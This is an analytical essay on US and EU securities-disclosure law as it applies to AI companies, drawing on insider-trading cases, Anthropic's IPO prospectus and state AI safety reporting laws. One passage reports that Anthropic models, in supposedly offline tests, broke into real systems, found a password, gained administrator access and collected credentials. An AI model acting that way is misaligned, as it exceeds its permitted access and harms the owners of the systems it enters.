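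Fewer people can sue over understatement than over hype, however. In 1975 the Supreme Court considered a complaint against Blue Chip Stamps, which had to offer shares to retailers at a discount under an antitrust settlement. One retailer said the company had made its prospectus too gloomy so that retailers would turn the offer down and it could sell their shares to the public for more. The Court held that only people who bought or sold shares can sue under Rule 10b-5. An investor who doesn't buy an AI company's shares because it denies having a lead therefore has no claim under the rule, even if the shares later triple. Shareholders who simply keep their shares can't sue either, and they benefit when the truth comes out.

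### A drill hole in Ontario

The leading case on withholding good news is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (Waterman, 1968). The mining company drilled its first hole near Timmins, Ontario, between 8 and 12 November 1963. The core contained about 1.2% copper and more than 8% zinc along some 600 feet. None of the experts who testified for the company had ever seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

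Texas Gulf Sulphur owned only part of the promising land. Its president ordered the exploration team to tell nobody, including other officers and directors, while the company bought the rest. The team hid the hole and drilled another where it expected to find nothing. By 27 March 1964 the company had enough of the land to resume drilling, and it did so on 31 March.

By April, rumours of a big discovery had reached the New York newspapers. On Sunday 12 April the company said in a press release that the reports exaggerated its operations and that "The drilling done to date has not been conclusive". Four days later it announced a find of at least 25 million tons of ore.

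| Date | What had happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1963 | Drilling began | $17.38 |
| 15 November | The first hole was complete | $18.00 |
| 13 December | Laboratory results had arrived | $20.88 |
| 31 March 1964 | Drilling resumed | $26.00 |
| 10 April | Last trading day before the gloomy release | $30.13 |
| 15 April | Day before the announcement | $29.38 |
| 16 April | The company announced the discovery | $36.38 |
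| 15 May | One month later | $58.25 |

Meanwhile, several insiders who knew about the first hole had been buying shares. Between mid-November and the end of March, they and the people they were said to have tipped off increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235. They also bought calls, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, on another 12,300. Charles Fogarty, the executive vice president, bought 3,100 shares between 12 November and 6 April, then drafted the press release that played down the discovery.

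Waterman and most of his colleagues on the appeals court did not object to the secrecy itself. They said that managers could use their business judgment to decide when to disclose, within the rules of the SEC and the exchanges, and that buying the land before disclosure served a valuable corporate purpose. This is the ruling's strongest support for an AI company that wants to protect a lead.

The judges treated the share purchases very differently. Anyone with material inside information had to disclose it or refrain from trading. Employees couldn't disclose the discovery without betraying the company, so they couldn't trade. The insiders argued that one hole doesn't prove there is a mine, but the judges thought even the possibility of such a rich mine was material. They also treated the insiders' own purchases as evidence of materiality, since some of them had never bought call options before.

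The duty to refrain from trading lasted until the news was public. Francis Coates, a director, attended the press conference on 16 April and phoned his son-in-law, a stockbroker, shortly before 10:20 to order 2,000 shares for family trusts. The news didn't appear on the main financial wire until 10:54, so the court found he had broken the law.

Three senior officers had also accepted stock options in February without telling the directors who granted them about the hole. The court held that two of the officers had violated the rule and ordered the company to cancel the third's option.

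The judges were less certain about the press release, which some brokers had read as encouraging. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the release would have misled a reasonable investor. But they said the company should have described the basic drilling results and let investors draw their own conclusions.

Judge Moore, who dissented, worried that people would accuse companies with large research departments of concealment for keeping quiet about promising results, and of lying for announcing results that later came to nothing. The majority's approach largely resolves the first worry, since a company may stay silent. The second is now less serious because later Supreme Court decisions require proof of scienter, whereas the judges in 1968 thought negligence could be enough for an injunction.

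Three years later another appeals court ruled on claims by shareholders who had sold after the gloomy release. One, Reynolds, sold 500 shares on the day of the announcement, before he heard about it. He testified that he would have doubled his holding if he had known about the first hole. Hill (1971), in *Walter A. Mitchell, Appellee and Cross-appellant, v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Company*, called the release deceitful. Hill left open whether the company would have had to speak had there been no rumours, but said that once it chose to answer them, it had to describe the situation accurately as it then knew it.

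### A model one year ahead

Suppose a listed AI company has 5 billion shares trading at $100 each, and its released models are about as good as its rivals'. In March it finishes testing a new model that it believes is 12 months ahead of anything its rivals have, and it plans to release the model in September. The release has an 80% chance of succeeding and adding $100 billion to the company's value. If investors knew all this, the shares would be worth about $116, so the model is almost certainly material.

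The company may say nothing about the lead for those six months, provided that no reporting rule requires disclosure. But it needs to review its earlier statements. If its chief executive told investors in January that the company was level with its competitors, that was true then but is now badly out of date. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made. The company certainly shouldn't repeat the statement, including by reusing January's slides at a conference in May.

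"No comment" is also lawful, and Blackmun wrote that it is generally equivalent to silence. But it keeps a lead secret only if the company uses it consistently. If the company truthfully denies rumours when it has nothing new, then says "no comment" once it has a lead, investors and rivals will work out why. It should therefore always refuse to discuss unreleased models, even when a denial would be true and convenient.

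It is dangerous for a company with an undisclosed lead to say "We are level with our competitors." If an analyst has asked whether the company has anything better in its laboratory, that answer is false. If the chief executive is comparing products on sale, the statement is accurate, but investors may still think it describes all of the company's technology. It would be much safer to say "Our released models are level with our competitors', and we don't discuss unreleased ones."

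The executives would find it hard to claim an honest mistake, because they have seen the test results. Suppose shareholders sell 200 million shares at $100 after the false answer. If they would have got $116 had they known the truth, they have lost $3.2 billion in total. The company might argue that it could lawfully have said nothing, which would have left the price at $100 anyway. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from the French media company Vivendi, saying the right comparison was with what would have happened if the company had told the truth.

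A company that buys back its shares while it has inside information breaks the law even if it has made no public statement, because it has the same duty as an insider to disclose the information or refrain from trading. If it spends $10 billion on 100 million shares at $100, the people who sell to it lose $1.6 billion and the remaining shareholders gain the same amount. Companies can avoid this problem by setting up an automatic buyback under a written plan before they have the inside information, as long as they don't then change the plan to take advantage of that information.

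In 2020 the oil refiner Andeavor agreed to pay the SEC $20 million over a $250 million buyback it had carried out while its chief executive was discussing a sale of the company. The SEC said the company's internal controls were too weak, because its lawyers had judged the talks immaterial without properly checking how likely a deal was. It didn't accuse Andeavor of fraud.

Private companies are not exempt. Stiefel Laboratories, a family-owned maker of skin treatments, bought shares back from employees for no more than about $16,500 each. Soon afterwards, GlaxoSmithKline bought the company for more than $68,000 a share, and in 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel over the buybacks. An unlisted AI company that buys shares from departing engineers while hiding a breakthrough from them would run a similar risk.

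Staff who know about the new model can't legally buy the company's shares or tip off their friends. An engineer who buys 1,000 shares in March to make $16,000 risks prison and would probably create evidence against her employer. If the company later claimed the test results were immaterial, investors would point to her purchases, as the judges did with Fogarty's.

An AI engineer can also get into trouble by trading in other companies' securities. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading. He had learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and then bought options on a similar company, Incyte. An engineer who bet against a rival's shares because she knew it was a year behind would invite the same accusation.

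The rule doesn't cover everyone who learns the secret. According to the SEC Historical Society, Texas Gulf Sulphur appeared to extend it to anyone who had confidential corporate information, and remained the leading decision on insider trading for a decade. In 1980 the Supreme Court narrowed the rule when it overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting. The duty has to come from a relationship of trust, not merely from having the information. A stranger who overhears two engineers on a train may therefore be free to trade even though the engineers are not.

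### Rules that push a listed company to disclose

The reporting rules make complete silence difficult. Item 303, which Mayer Brown's *Decision Alert* (2024) covers alongside Rule 10b-5, requires companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect, favourable or unfavourable, on their revenue or income.

But Item 303 concerns financial results more than technology. The company in the example might have to say that it expects higher sales from new products, or that it will need another $20 billion of computing power to serve them. It wouldn't have to give the model's test scores or say how far it leads its rivals, though a careful competitor could still learn something from the $20 billion figure.

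Companies must also list the main risks to their business, and they can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a software bug that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The Supreme Court could have decided how far this principle goes in a case about Facebook, but it dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on the question.

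This rule could indirectly expose a lead by making a company disclose the dangers that come with it. If an unreleased model had already broken into several computer systems during tests, it would be risky for the company to write "Our future models might become able to break into computer systems." To correct that sentence, the company would have to admit either that it had such a model or that its models in general had reached that level. But a company that is a year ahead can still truthfully say that "competitors may develop better models than ours."

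Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, prevents a listed company from telling only investors about a lead. If the company or one of its senior officials gives material information to fund managers, analysts or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must give everyone else the information at the same time. If an official discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within 24 hours. In 2022 AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle an SEC case over calls in which its staff privately gave sales figures to analysts at about 20 firms.

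An investor who agrees to keep the secret confidential can still hear it, but can't trade until it is public. The rule also doesn't cover briefings to government officials, or to customers and suppliers in the ordinary course of business. A private company can show an unreleased model to a few investors and sell them shares the next day. A listed company can't use such a demonstration to raise its share price without also informing its rivals.

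Stock exchanges have their own rules, which look stricter than the SEC's. Nasdaq tells companies to disclose material information promptly, but lets them wait if they can keep it confidential and early disclosure would harm their plans. An exchange may press a company to respond if its shares jump on a rumour. Investors generally can't sue over a breach of these rules, so they have less force than Rule 10b-5.

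### What a company may leave out

No US rule makes a company announce that it has finished training a model. Listed companies must report certain events to the SEC within four business days, including bankruptcies and changes of auditor, but scientific breakthroughs are not among them.

The annual report comes closer to requiring disclosure of a lead, since companies must describe their efforts to develop new products if this is material to understanding the business. They normally do so in very general terms. Apple can tell investors that it depends on introducing new products without describing next year's iPhone. An AI company can likewise say that it is training more capable models, and competitors will learn almost nothing they hadn't already assumed.

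Companies also have to publish their most important contracts, such as a large agreement for computing power. They don't need the SEC's permission to black out terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential, although the SEC can ask to see the full text. This often protects prices and technical specifications, but a company couldn't black out a commitment to spend $50 billion, because that is obviously material.

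These protections cover methods better than results. A company can probably keep a training technique out of its filings indefinitely, because investors care about the technique mainly for what it will earn. Once the new model begins to affect spending or sales, the company has to explain truthfully why its accounts changed.

### The European rule

By contrast, the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation generally requires a company whose shares trade on an EU market at its own request to publish inside information about itself as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The existence of a model a year ahead of its rivals would very probably qualify. The regulation does not bind an American company merely because Europeans own its shares.

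The company may delay publication if it meets three conditions. Until June 2026, these were that immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests, that the delay was unlikely to mislead the public, and that it could keep the information confidential. As an example of a legitimate interest, the EU's securities regulator describes a company that has developed a product or an invention and would endanger its intellectual property by publishing the news. This example fits an AI laboratory rather well. Fear that rivals would speed up is a slightly different interest, but a company could reasonably argue that it also qualifies.

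Since 5 June 2026, a company has had to publish only the final event of a long process, such as a merger negotiation, and not the intermediate steps. It must still keep those steps confidential, and people who know about them still can't trade. The change should help an AI company if training and testing count as steps towards a release. It will help less if a regulator decides that finishing the model is itself the final event.

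The EU also replaced the condition about misleading the public with a more specific one. The information a company holds back must not conflict with its latest public statement on the same subject. If the company in the example had said in May that it was level with its competitors, it would lose the right to delay and have to publish the information.

A company listed in Paris would also have to publish as soon as possible if a rumour became accurate enough to show that the information had leaked. For example, if a newspaper reported in June that the company had a model a year ahead of its rivals' and planned to release it in September, the company would have to confirm the story. A company listed only in New York could keep saying "no comment", at least until its exchange required more.

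## What do stock-market filings and other required reports reveal about a lead?

A company must describe its business before it sells shares to the public, even if it refuses to discuss its research. Anthropic did so in a 335-page prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. Competitors could learn a great deal from the prospectus about Anthropic's sales, costs and plans, but much less about its technology.

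Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC. Confidentiality keeps the figures from competitors while the SEC's staff ask questions. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its prospectus and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic announced its price range on 10 November, 15 days after it published its prospectus.

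Competitors didn't have to wait that long, because Reuters had seen the draft by late September. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) notes that the public version confirmed what Reuters had reported.

### What competitors could learn

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It took in another $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But growth from one quarter to the next fell from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

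The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives details that would be useful to a competitor's sales team. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months. Around 80% of revenue in the first half came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. Some large customers have committed to minimum spending, but others can reduce their use, which makes them easier for OpenAI or Google to win over.

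Anthropic also depends heavily on recent models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A competitor with a better model could therefore take business from Anthropic quickly. The figure also suggests that if Anthropic held back a much better model for a year, its sales would probably suffer unless its competitors were just as slow. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a passage from the draft that calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

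The amended prospectus put Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, at $895.4 billion on 30 September. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

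OpenAI probably learned more from this part of the prospectus than Google and Amazon did, because those two already knew what they had sold to Anthropic.

The prospectus also explained how Anthropic hopes to stay ahead. thezvi reads its core plan as "closing the loop", and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage when AI agents can build and train models themselves. Competitors already knew from Amodei's writing that Anthropic was working towards this, but they learned from the prospectus how much of the business Anthropic thinks depends on it.

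### What was blank or missing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, left the price and number of shares blank, which is normal for a first public filing. The National Law Review (2026) found gaps that were more surprising. The filing had no third-quarter revenue figure, although the quarter had ended almost four weeks earlier. Its table of contractual obligations was also empty, as it had been in the original draft and five confidential amendments.

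Anthropic filled in both a week later. It was probably still preparing its accounts when it left them blank, since a company hiding a bad quarter could have stopped at the June figures and left no conspicuous gaps. By then, some investors had heard more than the public. Khaleej Times reports that they cut their valuations of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event.

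A reader could also have worked out the missing revenue from other numbers. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported in its filing that it had about 5,300 staff and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the 12 months to September. That is roughly $35 billion in total. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion of this in the first half of 2026, which leaves $18.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2025 combined.

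Anthropic's revenue for the second half of 2025 was $3.4 billion, and the company was growing, so the final quarter must have brought in between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion. This puts the missing figure between $15.3 billion and $17 billion, and the amendment gave it as $16.96 billion.

Other figures were still blank on 2 November, including the run rate for the end of October. The National Law Review explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, then adding the two. Anthropic also didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni. It had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

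The most important gap for competitors concerned unreleased models. The filing did mention that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new "frontier" base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A competitor could conclude that Anthropic's next big model would arrive at least a month later than planned, but it couldn't work out the date without knowing the original schedule.

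Press accounts of the filing mention no test scores for this model and no estimate of Anthropic's lead over other developers. Financial Express (2026) reports only that the amended version named Google and OpenAI as Anthropic's main competitors among frontier developers. In November, employees told reporters that Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, but the published accounts of the prospectus give no indication of this.

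The filing described an accident in which four Anthropic models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, in sessions of about 10 to 34 hours of active work. NDTV reports that an early version of one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organization's system, collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic included this as a risk to its business, but a competitor can also learn from it that the models can keep working on a difficult task for more than a day.

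### Why risk factors sound modest

Anthropic's prospectus contains warnings that would be out of place in an advertisement. The company wrote that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way. It also wrote that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and that it didn't expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates.

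The law encourages this tone, because warnings help a company defend itself against lawsuits and boasts don't.

Anthropic's public filing gave 93 of its 335 pages (28%) to risk factors, compared with 38 of 277 (14%) in SpaceX's. In Anthropic's confidential draft, risk factors took up about 80 of 261 pages (about 31%). The added pages don't necessarily mean Anthropic had become more worried, since the whole document grew too. SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to write about, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company is more worried about its AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist, as saying that long lists of risks are common.

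Competitors should therefore ignore most of the modesty. A company with a 12-month lead and a company with none would both warn that rivals may build better models, so the warning doesn't help tell them apart. The disclosure of the delayed training run is much more informative, because a company that hadn't delayed anything couldn't truthfully have made it. The Indian Express reported a similarly informative admission, that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

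A prospectus is also meant to sell shares, so the sections outside the risk factors are bolder. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, quote Anthropic's belief that abundant AI will transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. This boast is about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

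### How partners' accounts give a company away

Anthropic's largest known computing contract became public months before Anthropic's own prospectus did, because SpaceX was also going public and disclosed the contract in its prospectus. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. The contract ran until May 2029.

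SpaceX had to explain its income, and it could hardly do that without describing a customer worth $15 billion a year. The disclosure also showed that xAI was renting an entire data centre to a competitor, which implies that xAI either has enough chips elsewhere or expects to earn more from the rent than from using the chips itself.

The arrangement had grown quickly by the time Anthropic's prospectus appeared in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is two and a half times the figure in SpaceX's prospectus.

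Filings by smaller partners also reveal details. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the blogger capefearadvisors cites a July filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf that describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery during 2027 and 2028. Filings by four other companies together describe about $35 billion of debt used to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. But a deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared only in a press release and not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings, so a competitor who read only filings would have missed it.

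OpenAI has never published its accounts, but Microsoft's contain some of the same information. Microsoft owns a large minority stake, and accounting rules make it report a share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. For July to September 2025, Microsoft reported a loss of $4.1 billion from OpenAI before tax. An outsider can estimate OpenAI's total loss by dividing this by the size of the stake. Microsoft's stake was 32.5% if we leave out OpenAI's latest funding rounds:

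$4.1 billion ÷ 0.325 ≈ $12.6 billion

After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at about 27%, counting all owners. Dividing Microsoft's pre-tax loss on the investment by that share implies that OpenAI lost about $15.2 billion. Some commentators got $11.5 billion by dividing Microsoft's after-tax loss of $3.1 billion by 27%, which is too low because it subtracts Microsoft's tax saving from OpenAI's loss.

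None of these figures shows how much cash OpenAI spent. Its reported loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 came mostly from revaluing investors' claims on the company, as did Anthropic's enormous losses in 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI because of the restructuring, not because OpenAI had become profitable.

Microsoft's accounts were more useful on computing power. At the end of 2025 it had $625 billion in unfulfilled contracts, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of that total. Competitors could therefore see that OpenAI had reserved around $280 billion of future services from Microsoft alone.

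### Two prospectuses from Hong Kong

Two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, published prospectuses in December 2025 and began trading in Hong Kong the following month. The prospectuses gave outsiders a rare look at the cost of following the leading AI companies. DeepSeek has never had to publish anything similar, which is one reason people still argue about its computers.

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million). It spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, about 70% of it on computing. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million, though much of the loss came from a change in the value of investors' shares. It spent $180 million on research and development.

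Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, or $388 million a month, about 19 times MiniMax's monthly research budget. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers. Even so, MiniMax was selling competitive models on a budget that would be very small for a large American laboratory.

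This is uncomfortable for a leader. If following is so cheap, competitors can stay close without matching its budget, and the leader's investors may wonder what the extra billions are buying. It was also uncomfortable for Zhipu and MiniMax, because it showed how little money they would have for a more expensive race.

Zhipu's prospectus also cited a consultancy's finding that the company was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose language models by revenue in 2024. That describes a commercial lead, and "independent" excludes giants such as Alibaba.

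### From computing power to a lead

Computing power is the best clue to technical strength that most of these filings contain. Suppose Anthropic used all 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 to train one model for 90 days. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 35% of that in practice, as DeepSeek seems to have done, the total would be:

220,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶

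That is about 180 times the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. A competitor can conclude that Anthropic is able to train a very large model, but not that it has done so, because the filings don't show how many of the chips are used to answer customers' questions.

A competitor can also convert a difference in computing power into a lead in months. Epoch AI has estimated that the training computation used by the best models has grown roughly fourfold each year in recent years. At that rate, a company that uses twice as much as its rival is six months ahead, because computation doubles every six months.

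However, a better training method can matter just as much. If the rival can get the same results with a third of the computation, it gains about nine and a half months. Someone who read only the filings would think the rival was six months behind when it was three and a half months ahead.

The filings contain almost no information about methods. Even Anthropic's voluntary report on AI-led research in June left out the figure that competitors would most want, which is how much of the company's progress came from that research. Tom's Hardware notes that the report didn't separate this from the progress due to more computing power, more data and human researchers. The report did disclose that Claude Mythos Preview had made some training code run about 52 times faster in an internal test, up from about three times for a model released the previous May.

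The accounts also omit training results. A successful run and a failed one can cost the same, so they look identical there until the company starts selling the new model or has to train another.

Large commitments also mostly fall due in later years. Only $69.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is still almost four times the annual rate of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, which suggests that Anthropic is preparing for a big expansion. But competitors can't tell how much of it is for training and how much is for serving customers.

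### Reports that safety laws require

Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Newer laws require AI companies, including private ones such as OpenAI, to report on safety risks.

| Rules | Who sees the reports | Models used only inside the company | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The public sees safety plans and reports on released models. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Included in the safety plan and in regular confidential summaries | Trade secrets and security details, which companies may black out. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests |
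| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The public, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office. Businesses that build on a model get some information, and the public gets a summary of the training data | Mostly exempt if the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights | Most technical documents, which officials must keep confidential |

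SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the company has released them. On the assumptions above, the chips at Colossus 1 would pass that threshold in about 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

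These companies must also publish a report when they release a new model that summarizes their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. A company that only uses a model internally doesn't have to publish this report. But it must still send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California officials may therefore learn about a powerful model before competitors do.

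However, they will learn about a lead only if the company sees a catastrophic risk in it. The next summary should mention a model that is a year ahead at hacking into power stations, but it might omit one that is a year ahead at writing software if the company sees no such risk.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large ones face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI told the public that none of its models could help make a biological weapon after its own tests had shown that an unreleased model could, it would risk breaking this law even if no investor had lost money. The law doesn't apply to a false claim that the same model is bad at mathematics.

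Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. California's definition is fairly narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, although the definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. The break-ins described in Anthropic's prospectus may not have qualified, since Anthropic found no injuries and no evidence that the models were trying to escape oversight. In that case, shareholder-protection law brought out more detail about the break-ins than California's safety law did.

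New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January, so it hasn't produced any incident reports yet.

The EU can sometimes learn about a model earlier. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. Under the law, companies are expected to know this before training ends, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. For a model meant for the European market, the notification could arrive months before the release.

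But the notification reveals very little about a lead. A training run on Colossus 1 would pass the EU's threshold in about a day and a half, so nearly every serious competitor will pass it too. The Commission can request more, including details of a model's design and training. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also give the AI Office a report on each such model's risks, usually by the time they release the model, but competitors see at most a summary.

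American regulators can also ask for more. The Indian Express reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, data privacy and the safety and security of its products. Anthropic had to tell investors about the demand but didn't have to show them its answers.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could see a model during training, whereas the public reports under SB 53 come out only when a model is released.

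By late October this was still a plan, at least for Anthropic. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will let the evaluators in but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators could expose a hidden lead if they can test every internal model and publish without permission, but not if they see only the models the company selects and report confidentially to its managers.

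Even an evaluator with full access to Anthropic couldn't measure a lead without comparable information from OpenAI and Google. An organization with people inside all three would know better than any of the companies who was ahead and by how much. The companies would probably want very strict promises of secrecy before agreeing to give it that access.

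## How far do executives' own words limit what a company can hide?

A company's executives tell the public a good deal about what it is building long before any outside evaluator starts work there. Their claims stay on record, so reporters, competitors and lawyers can compare them with what the company later says or leaves out.

Suppose a chief executive announces every quarter what share of the company's research its own AI does. He reports 10%, then 15%, then 22%, then stops reporting it. He has said nothing false, but competitors will suspect that the number has jumped or fallen, and they may ask the next engineer who leaves the company. A company that had never published the figure could keep quiet without anyone noticing.

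A change of tone can be just as revealing. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile, Amodei explains that as powerful AI came closer he had "wanted to say those things more forcefully, more publicly". A competitor could therefore roughly infer what he has seen from how alarmed he sounds. Suppose he publishes a frightening essay in 10% of ordinary months, but in 40% of the months after Anthropic finishes a much stronger model. An essay would then quadruple the odds that such a model exists, so a competitor who had put the chance at 20% should raise it to 50%.

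His essays are a less reliable gauge if he also writes them when Congress is debating a bill or Anthropic is about to sell shares. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a month before Anthropic's June essay on AI building AI, co-founder Jack Clark gave a simpler motive: "Tell the whole story." Axios pointed out that Anthropic had also built a brand on being the responsible lab.

Companies can also disown their earlier statements. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4, its first model at the third level, without fully defining the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic then said that its current policy did set capability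 thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. The 2023 promise led to an awkward article but didn't prevent the release.

### Altman's two messages of January 2025

On 5 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood the term. He added that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Fifteen days later, he complained on X that hype was out of control. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, and he told readers to "cut your expectations 100x".

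The two messages are compatible, because a company can know how to build something before it has built it. They also served different purposes. The blog post gave investors and recruits a reason to believe in OpenAI over several years. The second message followed an Axios report that Altman would soon brief US officials in private, which had set off rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI was about to release some ordinary products, which would have disappointed people expecting a superintelligence.

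Altman was still ambitious about the longer term. On 21 January, one day after telling everyone to calm down, he appeared at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

Altman's denial that OpenAI had already built AGI ("nor have we built it") limits the company more than its boast of being "confident", which is hard to disprove. If a former employee produced evidence that OpenAI had considered one of its systems to be AGI that January, people would quote the post back at Altman for years.

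### Ten problems that other people had solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website.

Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions in existing papers, which is useful but much less impressive than solving the problems itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

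The correction took about a day because the claim named a specific set of problems, an expert could look up the papers, and a competitor was happy to spread the news. By October 2026, OpenAI was backing many of its mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check.

Outsiders are much worse at correcting understatement than exaggeration. Bloom could show that a post was wrong to claim GPT-5 had solved ten problems, but he would have had nothing to correct if OpenAI had kept quiet about a model that really had solved them.

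### Anthropic's five accounts of its own progress

Anthropic described its progress to several audiences in the five months before its share offering. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published the June essay three days after the company submitted its draft prospectus. Amodei's essay on slowing down followed in September. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a technical report on the company's tests of the model. The prospectus and its first amendment came last.

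| Date in 2026 | Document | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Essay on AI building AI | Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and engineers ship about eight times as much code as before 2025 | Quantity of code |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | AI has been "advancing drastically faster" since the summer | Progress in general, with no figure |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained doubling of research speed due to AI | Speed of research |
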